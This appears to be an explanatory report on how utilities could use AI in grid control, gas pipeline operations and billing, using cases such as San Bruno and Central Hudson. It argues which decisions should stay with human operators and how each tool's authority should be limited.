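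Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that an operator may go an entire career without performing certain high-impact tasks, yet must stay competent to perform them. AI similarly has few real blackouts to train on, and it may lose its data links and cloud service during one. Operators should therefore approve every restoration step, and the restoration plan has to work without AI.

### eGridGPT, step by step

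Most of these tools do one job. NREL's eGridGPT is a design for an assistant that connects many of them. Choi and colleagues describe how it would work, and the sequence below combines their examples:

1. An operator asks a question, such as whether the grid would stay stable after a particular fault.
2. An AI program called the orchestrator writes a short computer program. This retrieves the necessary files and runs the control room's usual stability software with the operator's inputs.
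3. If the result shows cascading outages, the orchestrator writes another program to study possible remedies, such as changing generation or switching a line.
4. A digital twin simulates the proposed remedies to check the AI's answer.
5. A screen shows the operator the options and the data that bear on them.
6. The operator reviews the options, decides what to do and issues any instructions.

The main strength of this design is that conventional software does the physics calculations. The language model only chooses which calculation to run and presents the result, so an invented number is less likely to reach the operator. But the model can still run a correct calculation on the wrong equipment. If the operator asks about line 12 and the model tests line 21, the result may look sound. The screen should therefore show, in the operator's own terms, which equipment each study covered and when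 its data was collected.

NREL's digital twin uses a commercial energy management system and, for the western grid, a 2019 model with 8,387 substations. This is realistic enough for research, but a control room would need a current model that doesn't share its database with the assistant.

Grid data updates every 4 to 10 seconds, so a plan that was safe when checked may be unsafe by the time the operator approves it. The control room should repeat the check immediately before anyone acts. The programs that the orchestrator writes should run in an isolated environment with read-only data, because a coding error could otherwise send a command to the grid.

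The changing screen could help operators, who now use an average of eight monitors, but it could also hide a problem that the AI classified as irrelevant. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the same laboratory under its new name, NLR, lists a reluctance to oversimplify complex situations among the principles of reliable operation. A fixed overview of the whole grid should therefore stay visible beside the AI's selection.

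Choi and colleagues suggest that AI should pass the NERC operator exam as well as tests for specific tasks. The task tests are more important, since an exam can't show whether an AI assistant picks the right study when half the sensors are missing. Their report describes the design of eGridGPT but doesn't measure how often operators would catch its mistakes. Until someone measures this, eGridGPT is best suited to studies and training, with no connection to grid equipment.

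### The disagreement over faster autonomy

Large computing loads can disconnect from the grid faster than operators can respond. In May 2026, NERC issued its most serious level of alert about these loads, which include data centres. Cuthrell (2026) reports in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* that more than 1,000 MW had disconnected within seconds in some events. Losing that much demand leaves the grid with too much generation.

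Supporters of learned emergency control argue that software should act in such cases because people are too slow. HADREC, a project listed by Cassiadoro and colleagues, applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. Such a controller could learn how much load to disconnect and where, and might adapt to conditions that fixed settings don't suit. The time-budget test supports part of this argument.

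At a 2026 industry panel, Erin Henley of Duquesne Light said her company prioritized "repeatability over accuracy" because consistent results give field staff confidence. According to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, Matthew Rogers of Dominion Energy wanted AI to work inside the mapping and equipment systems that staff already use. Mike Kerrigan of Southern Company said adoption takes hold when people and AI get better results together than either could alone. The panel mostly discussed equipment inspections, so it is only indirect evidence about emergency control.

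Repeatability is a reasonable first requirement. A repeatable model can still make errors, but engineers can reproduce and correct consistent errors much more easily than intermittent ones.

Cassiadoro and colleagues also require that users be able to take over manually if a tool malfunctions, which is harder to reconcile with emergency control. Nobody can take over from a controller that finishes in two seconds, so people would have to limit beforehand when it may act and how much it may disconnect.

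People's slowness is a reason to automate, but not necessarily with a learned model. The grid already has fast systems that take a planned action when a specified failure occurs. NREL's model of the western grid includes 265 of these "remedial action schemes". A learned model could suggest better settings for them each day, engineers could test the settings in simulation, and the existing fixed logic could then use them. This would provide some of the benefit of learning and keep the final action predictable, but it wouldn't help with a combination of failures that nobody had anticipated.

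To justify direct control, researchers would need to show that a learned controller outperforms the best fixed scheme on disturbances it was not trained on. They should also report every case where it made the outcome worse, since an average could hide a rare blackout. Until a utility has that evidence for its own grid, it should run the controller only in simulation and shadow mode.

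## Gas operations: which decisions stay with people

Pipelines hold a reserve of gas, so controllers often have more time to think than grid operators do, but they can undo fewer of their mistakes. Leaking gas can explode, and a utility that cuts off a neighbourhood by mistake can't restore service just by reopening a valve.

### Why gas service is slow to restore

Engineers call the compressed gas inside a pipeline "line pack". Suppose a section of pipeline holds 60 million cubic feet and needs at least 40 million to keep its pressure high enough. If customers on a cold morning use 5 million cubic feet an hour more than the section receives, the controller has four hours to find more supply. A low-pressure main under a street stores very little gas, so a shortage there may leave the controller only minutes to respond.

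If gas pressure falls too far, pilot lights and burners go out. When the gas comes back, an appliance without a working safety shutoff can fill a room with unburned gas. Technicians therefore close the valve at every meter, clear any air from the mains and restore the pressure. They then return to each building to check for leaks and relight the appliances. At 10 minutes per shutoff and 30 per relight, the visits to 10,000 customers would take about 6,700 hours. A hundred technicians working ten hours a day would need almost a week, even if every customer were at home.

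So whether staff can reverse an action depends on how far its effects have gone:

| Action | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Lower a pressure setting | Yes, until appliances start to go out |
| Raise a pressure setting | Only partly; the extra gas stays in the pipe until customers use it or staff release it |
| Close a valve | They can reopen the valve in minutes, but relighting may take days |
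| Dismiss a report of a gas smell | Yes, until the gas ignites, but nobody may be looking for it |

A limit on an AI tool should account for the remaining margin as well as the size of each command. For example, a separate program could block any supply reduction that would leave less than two hours before the first customers lose pressure.

### San Bruno, September 2010

On September 9, 2010, a gas transmission pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had installed a badly welded section in 1956, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company. The flaw grew over the years until a rise in pressure broke the pipe.

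The pressure rise began with electrical work at the Milpitas Terminal, 39 miles away. At 5:21 p.m. a short circuit cut power to devices that measured the pressure, according to CPUC, California's utility regulator. Without their signal, the pressure-regulating valves opened fully. The control room received over 60 alarms within a few seconds (CPUC, 2012), but workers at the terminal didn't know the valves had opened until a controller told them at 5:25.

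The work form had no sequence of steps and no explanation of which equipment the work would affect. A technician at the terminal had phoned the control room twice that afternoon with basic questions, including whether valves on the incoming lines would close if they failed. The NTSB concluded that, with proper planning, staff might have locked the regulating valves in position beforehand. For any AI tool that sends signals to a valve, a utility should likewise ask what the valve does when the signal stops.

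A backup valve that needed no electronic signal limited the pressure, which reached about 386 pounds per square inch (psi) according to one CPUC account and at least 396 psi according to another. Both figures are below 400 psi, the maximum allowable pressure PG&E gave for the line, according to NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010). A software limit of 400 psi would therefore not have prevented the rupture, because that limit assumed the pipe was sound.

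The pipe broke at about 6:11 p.m., and PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas:

- **6:18:** an off-duty employee reported an explosion to PG&E's dispatch centre. Five minutes later, the centre sent one service representative to look, but no crew qualified to close the valves.
- **6:35:** two mechanics reported to a company yard on their own initiative.
- **6:55:** one controller told the dispatch centre that Line 132, the transmission line, was feeding the fire. Another still believed that a smaller distribution line had broken.
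- **7:06:** the mechanics left the yard without waiting for official orders.
- **7:29:** the control room closed remote valves at Martin Station.
- **7:30 and 7:46:** the mechanics closed the valves on either side of the break by hand.

One controller later said he knew within seven minutes that Line 132 had broken, but the mechanics didn't set off for another 48 minutes. Nobody was clearly in command, several controllers phoned the same supervisor, and staff spent much of the first 90 minutes briefing other PG&E employees.

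An AI tool that detected the rupture immediately would have saved little time unless someone had the authority and duty to act on its warning. It might have settled the disagreement in the control room, since PG&E had no real-time leak detection and few pressure sensors on the line. A tool that kept a shared, current summary of the emergency could also have spared controllers some phone calls, without needing access to the valves.

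### Six processes

| Process | What AI can supply | Cost of a missed hazard | Cost of a false alarm | Step that needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and compressor control | Demand forecasts and suggested settings | Rupture, or thousands of customers without gas | Wasted fuel or an unnecessary change | Approving settings outside a narrow range |
| Leak detection | A warning that gas is missing | Explosion | A crew visit | Checking the site before closing the alarm |
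| Emergency odour calls | A suggested priority | Explosion in a home | A technician's visit | Inspecting the building |
| Excavation damage | A risk score for each planned dig | A broken pipe | Time spent watching a safe dig | Locating and marking the pipes |
| Pipe replacement | A ranking by likely failure | A dangerous pipe stays in use for years | Money spent on a sound pipe | Approving the ranking and its data |
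| Remote valve closure | The likely location of a break and the valves that isolate it | A longer fire | Days of relighting | Deciding to close, unless a fixed safety device acts first |

### Pressure and compressors

Compressors use a lot of energy, and AI could reduce that use by forecasting demand and building up line pack before the morning peak. Changes to compressor settings usually take hours to have an effect, so a controller could approve a range of settings at the start of a shift and let the tool make small adjustments within it. A setting outside the range would need new approval.

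Pressure regulators close to customers need the permission table's stricter limit, under which AI can only recommend a change, because the downstream pipes store so little gas.

San Bruno is also a reason to keep the tool's upper limit near the pressure the pipe has recently held, even if the legal maximum is higher. Engineers who know the pipe's condition should decide whether to raise it to a pressure it hasn't held for years. The equipment that prevents excess pressure has to work even when the AI, its sensors and its power supply all fail.

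### Leak detection

A real-time leak detection system calculates the expected pressure and flow and raises an alarm when the measurements don't match. Detecting leaks is harder for gas than for oil because gas compresses. If 10 million cubic feet enter a pipeline in an hour and 9.8 million leave, the rest may have leaked or may still be in the pipe as added line pack.

Flowstate (2026), which sells leak detection software, has launched a machine-learning product for this problem. It learns how a pipeline normally behaves, estimates how much gas the line should contain and reports how uncertain that estimate is. The company tested it on a high-pressure gas test loop and an ethylene pipeline, and says it detected simulated leaks without false alarms during normal changes in operation. The announcement doesn't give the number or duration of the tests or the smallest leak detected, so a buyer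 can't apply the 3/*n* rule.

A missed leak can kill people, so the AI should supplement, not replace, existing leak surveys and pressure alarms. When the AI raises an alarm, a controller can compare it with other readings, but only a worker with a gas detector should be able to close the case as harmless. The worker should also check the surrounding area, because gas can travel underground before it surfaces.

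### A worked example: sorting odour calls

Gas utilities add a strong smell to gas so people can notice a leak, and they normally send someone to investigate every report. Investigators often find nothing dangerous, so a utility might want an AI classifier to read call transcripts and dismiss harmless reports.

Suppose a utility gets 20,000 odour calls a year, of which 1,000 involve a dangerous leak. The classifier recognises 98% of the leaks and correctly dismisses 60% of the harmless calls.

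| | Send a technician | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous leak (1,000 calls) | 980 | 20 |
| No dangerous leak (19,000 calls) | 7,600 | 11,400 |

If each visit costs $150, dismissing 11,420 calls saves about $1.7 million. But the classifier has also dismissed 20 dangerous leaks. If one in 200 such leaks causes an explosion, and an explosion costs $50 million, including a value for deaths and injuries, each missed leak has an expected cost of $250,000, for a total of $5 million a year. The utility would lose more than it saved and cause one extra explosion every ten years on average.

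On these figures, one missed leak costs as much as about 1,670 needless visits. Dismissing a call makes financial sense only if the chance of a dangerous leak is below $150 ÷ $250,000, or 0.06%. Among the calls this classifier dismisses, the chance is 0.18%, about three times that limit. To show that a better classifier met the limit, the utility would have to visit about 5,000 dismissed calls and find no dangerous leaks.

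The result depends heavily on the assumption that one in 200 missed leaks causes an explosion. If only one in 2,000 did, the expected cost would fall to $500,000 a year, and dismissing calls would appear to save money. A utility can't easily measure this probability because its technicians normally find and stop the leaks. Dismissing calls would therefore be a gamble on an uncertain estimate, and the households in danger would not be the ones that benefited most from the savings.

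The utility should still send a technician for every call and let the classifier raise a call's priority but never lower it. Moving one call forward can delay another, so every call also needs a maximum response time. The classifier could also look for patterns across calls. Fifteen reports from a few streets within ten minutes may mean excess pressure, as in the Merrimack Valley, and should go to the control room at once.

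A model can misinterpret a call transcript. "The smell has gone" may mean that the gas has dispersed, or that the caller can no longer smell it. If there is any sign of danger, the call-taker should not wait for the model's score before telling the caller to leave the building.

As a rough comparison from electricity, iTnews' *Essential Energy turns to AI for safety inspections* reports that an Australian utility expected an AI system to spot safety-related data in field workers' notes in 76% of cases, compared with 59% for its existing rules. That improvement would be useful for finding extra hazards, but a classifier that caught 76% of the dangerous leaks in the example would miss 240 of them.

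### Excavation damage and pipe replacement

In the United States, people planning to dig are supposed to notify a central service so that utilities can mark their buried pipes. Irth (2026), a software company, sells AI that scores the risk of damage and looks for problems in this process. A utility can use such scores to decide which digs to supervise.

Suppose 50,000 planned digs lead to 100 damaged pipes, and the 5% of digs with the highest risk scores account for 30 of them. Supervising those 2,500 digs could prevent damage to up to 30 pipes, but the other 70 are at digs with lower scores. A low score is therefore no reason to skip locating and marking the pipes. The person at the site should also be able to stop the work if the markings don't match what they find.

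Irth also sells machine-learning software that classifies pipe defects and predicts how corrosion will grow. Engineers can use such predictions to decide which pipes to repair or replace first. When the budget is fixed, a false alarm can reduce safety as well as waste money, because replacing a sound pipe may delay work on a dangerous one.

A pipe ranking depends on the quality of its records. PG&E's inspection programme failed to find the bad weld at San Bruno, and a model trained on that programme's results could have missed it too. The NTSB found that a pressure test would probably have revealed the defect, but regulators had exempted older pipelines from testing. An engineer should approve each ranking, investigate further where records are missing and have crews inspect a random sample of low-ranked pipes.

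*Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), from the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), proposes updating the criteria for responding to pipe defects. The agency argues that modern engineering methods let companies identify and schedule repairs more effectively and at lower cost. If a company used AI for part of that analysis under the proposed criteria, an error could postpone a repair that the current criteria would require sooner.

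### Remote valve closure

The case for fast closure is strong, but closing valves quickly doesn't necessarily require AI. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PHMSA, a companion to the PG&E letter, reports that pressure at Martin Station fell from 386 to 200 psi in three minutes. That drop would have been more than enough to trigger a conventional automatic shutoff valve near the break.

The usual objection to automatic valves is that normal pressure swings may close them by mistake. At 7:25 p.m. on the night of the San Bruno fire, a controller said he would rather have mechanics close the valves by hand so that as few customers as possible lost gas. Two minutes later, a supervisor at the scene asked him to close the remote valves, and he did. The work of relighting customers' appliances explains his reluctance, but he shouldn't have had to weigh it against a fire that was already burning.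 The company could have settled which came first in a written procedure years before.

PG&E had made a different argument against the valves in a 2006 memorandum, claiming that most damage occurs in the first 30 seconds. No valve could have prevented the first explosion, but the NTSB found that the long fire spread to more homes and kept emergency crews out. A PG&E manager acknowledged that remote valves could have saved about an hour.

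If closing a valve within minutes matters but closing it within seconds adds little benefit, a controller usually has time to confirm a break first. The AI can combine pressure readings with emergency calls, identify the valves on each side of the break and estimate how many customers would lose gas. The controller should then be able to close the valves without asking a manager. Some newer automatic valves learn a line's normal pressure changes, alert the control room when a change reaches the trigger for closing and let the controller override the closure (level 6 on the automation scale).

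These plans also depend on valves that work. According to PHMSA, companies must currently make rupture-mitigation valves operational within 14 days of putting a new or replaced pipeline segment into service. After gas industry groups called the deadline disproportionately burdensome, the agency proposed in 2026 to extend it to 90 days. An AI tool should show which valves aren't yet usable, or a controller may rely on one that can't close.

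### The control-room management rule

PHMSA's control-room management rule, 49 CFR 192.631, already covers many of the conditions that affect human oversight. The agency published it in the Federal Register (2009) nine months before San Bruno, but companies didn't have to follow its procedures until later. The rule applies to gas companies whose controllers use SCADA to monitor and control pipelines.

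| Duty | What the rule requires | How an AI tool could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Define the controller's role in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions | State which actions the tool may take and that the controller can reject its advice |
| Fatigue | Allow enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and limit working hours | Don't use the tool to justify longer shifts, because a tired controller still has to check it |
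| Alarms | Review false, silenced and disabled alarms monthly, and check at least every 15 months that controllers have time to respond | Include any alarms the tool has hidden or downgraded, and count its own alerts as work |
| Training | Use a simulator or tabletop exercise to practise recognising abnormal conditions | Include wrong advice, missing data and a sudden loss of the tool |
| SCADA changes | Check displays against field equipment after relevant changes, and involve the control room in planning | Confirm that the tool reads the right sensor, and repeat its tests after an update |

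The rule also requires companies to test backup SCADA systems and their communication plan for manual operation at least every 15 months. A company could run the manual operation test with its AI tools switched off. Checking a display against a sensor doesn't test values that an AI model has calculated, so the company would need to test those separately.

The 2009 rule defines a controller as "a qualified individual" with operational authority and accountability, which software can't be. Under PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), a person who monitors SCADA and tells others to act also counts as a controller. An AI tool that monitored SCADA and sent instructions to field crews would therefore be doing a controller's job without being qualified for it.

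Companies must also define who else may direct or overrule a controller under *La. Admin. Code tit. 43 § XIII-2731*, Louisiana's copy of the gas rule. An inspection form from the South Dakota PUC, the state's utility regulator, cites PHMSA guidance that a supervisor may direct a controller on a safety-related task only if the supervisor is qualified on that console. It would be strange to give an AI tool more authority than an unqualified supervisor, so the safest reading is that the tool may advise the controller but not give orders.

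A 2017 amendment requires training to include other people who work with controllers, according to Pipeline Performance Group's *Team Resource Management* (2026). San Bruno shows why dispatchers and field supervisors belong in this training. A company that uses AI should also include the tool's owner, who may have to explain a strange output during an emergency.

As published in 2009, the rule exempts control rooms from most duties, including alarm management and training, if they handle only distribution to fewer than 250,000 service connections. The fatigue requirements still apply. Small utilities should adopt the other duties voluntarily, because they can buy the same AI tools as large ones without having to meet the same control-room standards.

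### Thin evidence from gas utilities

Gas utilities' own results from AI projects in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Flowstate and Irth describe what their products can do, but neither company's announcement gives the rate of missed hazards in a utility's daily work. Irth's announcement is about a Microsoft software certification, which doesn't measure that rate. A buyer should ask how many real leaks or damaged pipes there were in each trial, how many the tool missed and how staff learned of the missed ones.

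PHMSA's position on AI is also hard to determine. The control-room rule doesn't mention AI, and the agency's 2026 proposals on repairs and valves don't settle how much authority an AI tool may have over a pipeline. PHMSA does publish answers about how the rule applies to particular control-room arrangements, so a company that wants AI to direct field crews or change pressure settings could ask the agency, or the state regulator that inspects its pipelines, before buying the tool.

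## Billing, disconnection and customer service: which decisions stay with people

A billing error can eventually leave a household without power over a debt it never owed. AI can do much of the routine work safely, but a person should decide whether to disconnect a home, accuse a customer of theft, refuse a medical protection or enforce a disputed debt.

### From the meter reading to disconnection

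A bill starts with a meter reading or, if there isn't one, an estimate based on past usage. The billing system multiplies the usage by the approved prices, adds taxes and subtracts credits. It holds unusual bills for staff to check and issues the rest. The customer then pays, or the utility automatically debits the customer's bank account. Unpaid bills go to collection and can lead to disconnection.

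| Step | A possible AI use | When an error becomes hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | Spot a faulty meter or a misread dial | When months pass before the next reading |
| Estimation | Predict usage when there is no reading | When months of low estimates lead to one very large bill |
| Calculation | Look for bills that don't match the approved prices | When the same wrong price reaches every customer on a tariff |
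| Checking | Rank unusual bills for staff to review | When the bill goes out |
| Payment | Answer questions about the bill | When the money leaves the customer's bank account |
| Collection | Predict who will fall behind and suggest a payment plan | When the utility reports the debt to a credit agency |
| Disconnection | List the accounts that meet the legal conditions | When the power goes off |

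Conventional software should still do the calculation, because approved prices are exact and a language model can make arithmetic mistakes that a fixed formula can't.

### Central Hudson's new billing system

The best-documented recent billing failure began on September 1, 2021, when Central Hudson switched to a new system. The company serves about 300,000 electric and 84,000 gas customers in New York's Hudson Valley and had spent more than $88 million on the upgrade. According to the New York State Department of Public Service's *Investigation Report* (2022), Central Hudson overcharged more than 8,050 accounts, and more than 4,800 customers went over three months without a bill.

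The investigators blamed programming errors and inadequate training, testing and staffing. They did not identify AI as a cause, and neither did the published findings on the other utilities described below. These cases are still useful because an AI tool could make similar mistakes on the same scale.

Central Hudson's limits for flagging unusual bills were far too high. The system held a bill for review if it exceeded $4,000 for a household, $30,000 for a small business or $60,000 for an industrial customer, regardless of the customer's usual bill. A household that normally paid $150 could therefore receive a $3,900 bill without crossing the limit.

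Automatic payments made the errors worse. Central Hudson withdrew $12,107.52 and $16,212.74 for two accounts held by one customer, whose bills were typically about $500. It refunded the money in January 2022 after the customer reported the error, but six months later the customer still didn't know the correct charges. The company also withdrew payment for several months of delayed bills at once from over 30,000 customers, taking more than $16 million in total, or roughly $530 each on average.

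Staff couldn't keep up with the bills and accounts that needed attention. Alerts rose from 895 before the switch to more than 60,000 in March 2022. Clearing 60,000 alerts at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours. The planned training included no hours on complex billing, although complex bills, such as those for customers with solar panels, were the main reason for buying the system. Less than three weeks before the launch, the company stopped timing trainees on key tasks, and it lowered its proficiency target from 70% to 60%.

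Central Hudson had also changed how it estimated bills, which matters because it reads meters only every other month. It told the regulator that it had not tested or studied the effects but expected no significant change for 95% of customers. Among its electric customers, the other 5% would be about 15,000 accounts. A utility should therefore test a new estimation model on each type of customer separately.

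In June 2024 the state approved a $62.59 million settlement, which shareholders had to pay, according to Most's *Central Hudson must pay* (2024).

### Estimated readings and misleading measures

Auditors have found related problems at two larger New York utilities, NYSEG and its sister company RG&E. The state released the audit, which made 128 recommendations, on May 19, 2025, according to The Evening Sun's *NYSEG And RG&E Audit Alleges Multiple Violations* (2025). Its findings included inaccurate bills, misleading customer-service measures and long-term reliance on estimated readings, according to FingerLakes1's *Audit slams NYSEG, RG&E for service failures* (2025). The companies had also failed to keep some billing records, according to The Evening Sun's *NY State Senator Oberacker Calls For Investigation Of NYSEG Following Critical Audit* (2025). Without those records, staff may be unable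 to work out what a customer should have paid.

NYSEG blames the pandemic for the rise in estimated bills and has hired more staff for billing and meter reading. But auditors also criticised how its parent company, Avangrid, rewarded managers. WXXI News (2025) reported that bonuses depended on combined results across the group, so managers could receive them even when NYSEG and RG&E performed badly. A utility that uses AI in billing should judge the responsible managers by the error rate in their own area.

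An audit of National Grid's New York utilities followed in June 2026 and made 72 recommendations. Auditors found tens of thousands of accounts with estimated bills, and faulty meter-reading equipment left many customers without an actual reading for months, according to Hoodline's *State Watchdog Rips National Grid Over New York Billing Woes* (2026), a news summary produced with AI assistance. Better estimates would have made those bills more accurate, but might also have made the faulty equipment easier to ignore. The utility should therefore limit how many estimated bills in a row an account can receive before someone visits the meter.

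### A rule for finding wrong bills

If a utility with 2 million accounts gets 0.1% of its bills wrong, it sends 2,000 wrong bills every month. Complaints won't reveal most of them. If one affected customer in 20 complains, staff receive 100 complaints, mixed in with thousands of calls about bills that are high but correct. Few customers notice an $8 overcharge, and fewer report a bill that is too low. Even at Central Hudson, where many errors were obvious, the state didn't announce an investigation until more than six months after the switch.

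The utility can find more errors by combining three checks before it sends bills. Suppose it prepares a batch of 100,000 bills on each of 20 working days a month, and 100 bills in each batch are wrong.

The utility begins by holding for review any bill that is more than double or less than half what it would expect for that customer, given past usage, the weather and current prices. Suppose 100 bills are wrong, and this check holds 60 of them along with 500 correct ones. At five minutes each, the 560 reviews take about 47 hours, or a day's work for six people. The check misses the other 40 wrong bills because their amounts are within the expected range.

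Staff then recalculate a random sample of 300 of the remaining bills from the meter readings and the published prices. The main purpose of the sample is to find errors that many bills share. If a wrong price affects 1% of the batch, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of those bills. It has only about one chance in nine of including any of the 40 wrong bills.

The third check is a halt on the whole batch, which applies if:

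- the system holds more than 1% of the bills, nearly twice the normal share;
- the sample contains two or more errors; or
- the sample contains one error whose cause, such as a wrong price, would affect other bills.

At the normal error rate, a sample would contain two errors only about once in 150 batches, so this condition would cause one or two unnecessary halts a year. If a fault affected 2% of bills, the sample would contain at least two affected bills 98% of the time.

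Two billing errors in Rhode Island show why a utility needs more than one check on its bills. Both are listed in *RIE Billing System Evaluation* (2026) by Guidehouse & Van Reen, consultants to the state's regulator. In December 2024 about 37,000 bills, or 10% of the total, failed because a credit was larger than the charge. A limit on the share of unusual bills would have stopped that batch. In May 2025 Rhode Island Energy changed a seasonal gas price late, which affected up to 76,861 accounts. Those bills may have looked normal because the old price had recently been correct, but recalculating a sample with the new price would have exposed the error.

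Random samples can still miss errors in small groups. At Central Hudson, 399 customers with solar panels or similar equipment overpaid because the system didn't properly update their credits for earlier generation. Suppose 400 of a utility's 5,000 solar customers have the same problem. The 6,000 bills sampled each month would include only about one of their bills, while a separate sample of 50 solar bills would include about four. The utility should also take separate samples of low-income customers, recently changed tariffs and accounts that an AI tool has altered.

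AI can help staff by sorting the held bills by likely cause, but it should not release them. The program that recalculates the sample needs its own copy of the approved prices, just as a physics check needs its own network data.

Halting a batch can also harm customers, who may later face several bills at once. The utility should stop automatic withdrawals and late fees for any batch it holds, and let customers spread the delayed charges over several months. It could also require the customer's consent to any automatic withdrawal of more than twice the usual amount, a rule that by itself would have stopped the $12,107.52 withdrawal.

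### Correcting the error on every account

When staff find one wrong bill, they need to identify every account with the same fault, including those of customers who haven't complained. A closer check often reveals more errors. According to Ocean State Media's *Audit*, auditors examining the Rhode Island government's 2,250 energy accounts first found about $1 million in overcharges, then more than $2 million when they looked more closely.

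Corrected bills can also be wrong. Guidehouse and Van Reen found two reissued bills that still named the wrong energy supplier. In another case, the company reissued five bills that had charged a household the wrong rate. It spread six months of usage evenly across the days, although it had real readings and prices had changed twice in that time. A corrected bill should therefore go through the same checks as a new one.

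The utility should pause collection on every affected account until staff have confirmed the right amount. An AI tool can start the pause by itself because a short delay in collecting a valid debt costs little. Reducing balances is riskier because the tool could give away money or hide a fault, so it should do this only under the kind of cap on accounts described in the section on decision limits.

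### Decisions that need a person first

Disconnection for an unpaid bill is not urgent, so an employee has time to review it. Where meters have a remote switch, the utility can disconnect a home without visiting it and may not notice an oxygen machine or a newborn baby. The employee should confirm, without relying on the AI tool's list of accounts, that the debt is based on actual meter readings, that the customer received proper notice and has no open dispute or payment plan, and that no medical or weather protection applies.

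Disputed debts need human review because the utility's records may be wrong. When Guidehouse and Van Reen examined a sample of debts that Rhode Island Energy had written off as uncollectable, they found about $128,000 in incorrect bills on six accounts. On three of them, the final meter reading was lower than the one before, and the system calculated usage as if the meter had passed its highest number and restarted from zero. On a five-digit meter, a fall from 45,000 to 44,900 would then appear as 99,900 units of usage. An AI model trained on such records to predict who won't pay would learn to treat the utility's mistakes as customers' unpaid debts.

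Theft detection has the same false-alarm problem as the search for rare faults. Suppose 10,000 of 2 million customers are stealing electricity, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 8,000 thieves and 19,900 honest customers. An empty house, a broken meter or new solar panels can all look like theft in the data. The AI may request an inspection, but a trained employee should examine the meter and hear the customer's explanation before the utility makes an accusation.

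Identifying vulnerable customers is a better use of AI, since it could find people who need help but haven't asked for it. However, customers who rarely use digital services may be missing from the training data, so a model could overlook people who most need help. The utility should use AI only to add people to its list of vulnerable customers, and should continue to accept requests by phone and post. Even adding people raises a privacy problem, because a family may not want its electricity supplier to infer an illness from the power it uses at night.

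These examples support different treatment for actions that help a customer and actions that harm one:

| Decision | What AI may do alone | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Delay it | Check the account and approve it |
| Suspected theft | Request an inspection | Inspect the meter and decide |
| Medical protection | Add a temporary protection | Refuse or remove a protection |
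| Disputed debt | Pause collection | Decide the dispute |
| Payment plan | Offer any plan from a published list | Refuse a plan or agree to special terms |
| Question about a bill | Answer from the account and published prices | Take over when the customer asks |

### Chatbots, voice agents and payment plans

Customers with routine questions need an easy way to reach a person, but a person does not need to approve every answer. Ofgem reported in a consultation that energy companies already use AI to summarise case histories and draft email replies for staff. A chatbot that answers customers directly is riskier than these uses because no staff member reads its answers first.

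Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that she can pay on the 30th, but the collection system still has a deadline of the 15th. She could lose power after doing what the utility told her. The chatbot should therefore offer only dates that the collection system has accepted and recorded. If it offers another date by mistake, the utility should honour that date.

Payment plans need similar limits. If each accepted plan counts as a success, a model might learn to offer short, expensive plans to the people likely to accept them. The utility can prevent some of this by publishing the available plans and showing every eligible customer the same list. It should also measure how many customers complete their plans, because a plan that someone can't afford only postpones the disconnection.

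Voice agents, which talk to customers by phone, can mishear an account number or struggle with an accent, so they should repeat important details back to the caller. They should transfer the call to a person immediately if the caller mentions medical equipment, a gas smell or being unable to pay. Utilities should track how many callers ask for a person, how long they wait and whether they have to call again about the same problem. These are better measures than the share of calls that never reach an employee, which counts a caller who gives up as a success.

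### The case for automation

People also make billing mistakes and cause delays. Central Hudson billed some solar customers by hand, and a staff shortage contributed to a backlog. The customer with the two large withdrawals also said that several calls to the company went unanswered. A reliable automated service, available at any hour and in several languages, could have told that customer immediately what the company had charged and why.

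Automation can also make treatment more consistent. Two employees may interpret the same hardship rule differently, or be more generous to a caller who argues well. Software that applies a fixed rule gives callers in the same circumstances the same answer. An error in the rule affects every customer it covers, but staff can find those accounts more easily than they could trace errors in hundreds of individual judgements. This argument is weaker for language models because their answers can vary.

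These benefits justify automating most answers and many decisions in the customer's favour, but not disconnection, because the few minutes an employee spends reviewing a case are minor compared with the harm of a mistake.

### Ofgem's guidance on AI and consumers

Britain's Ofgem has published some of the most detailed advice on AI for energy companies. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (May 20, 2025) sets out good practice under existing rules. Its four aims are safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability.

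Ofgem warns that poorly designed customer service AI could give customers inaccurate or irrelevant information and lead to unfair treatment. It advises companies to assess the risks, test and monitor the tool, train staff to recognise unfair treatment and give customers a way to put things right. It recommends human oversight from the earliest stage, but tells companies to consider overconfidence in AI as well as distrust of it.

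The guidance is voluntary, but the binding licence conditions behind it already require companies to treat customers fairly, and Ofgem can fine companies up to 10% of their turnover for breaking the rules. Ofgem says that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach, and that a company can't outsource responsibility to its supplier.

Energy UK (2025), which represents energy companies, called parts of the draft too prescriptive and wanted "could be" in place of "should be". One of its examples was an expectation that every organisation would appoint an AI officer. In the final version, companies are asked only to consider the benefits of appointing one.

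The second edition of Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, published on May 13, 2026, puts more emphasis on explaining AI to the people it affects. Companies should tell customers when they are using AI, why, and what it means for them. They should also record the basis for AI decisions and let users escalate any that seem wrong, biased or unclear.

The new edition also covers detailed data on energy use, which can show when people are at home. Ofgem warns that a supplier could use AI to infer a household's social and economic circumstances, and that these inferences could affect the household's prices or access to services without the customers knowing. A company should therefore explain the main factors behind any AI decision that materially affects a customer.

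The regulator Ofgem and the Energy Ombudsman, which settles energy disputes, are more direct about access to people in their separate advice to the public, *Understanding AI in the energy sector*. They expect companies to make it easy to speak to a human and to offer alternatives to digital tools. Customers can complain to their supplier first, then take an unresolved complaint to the ombudsman.

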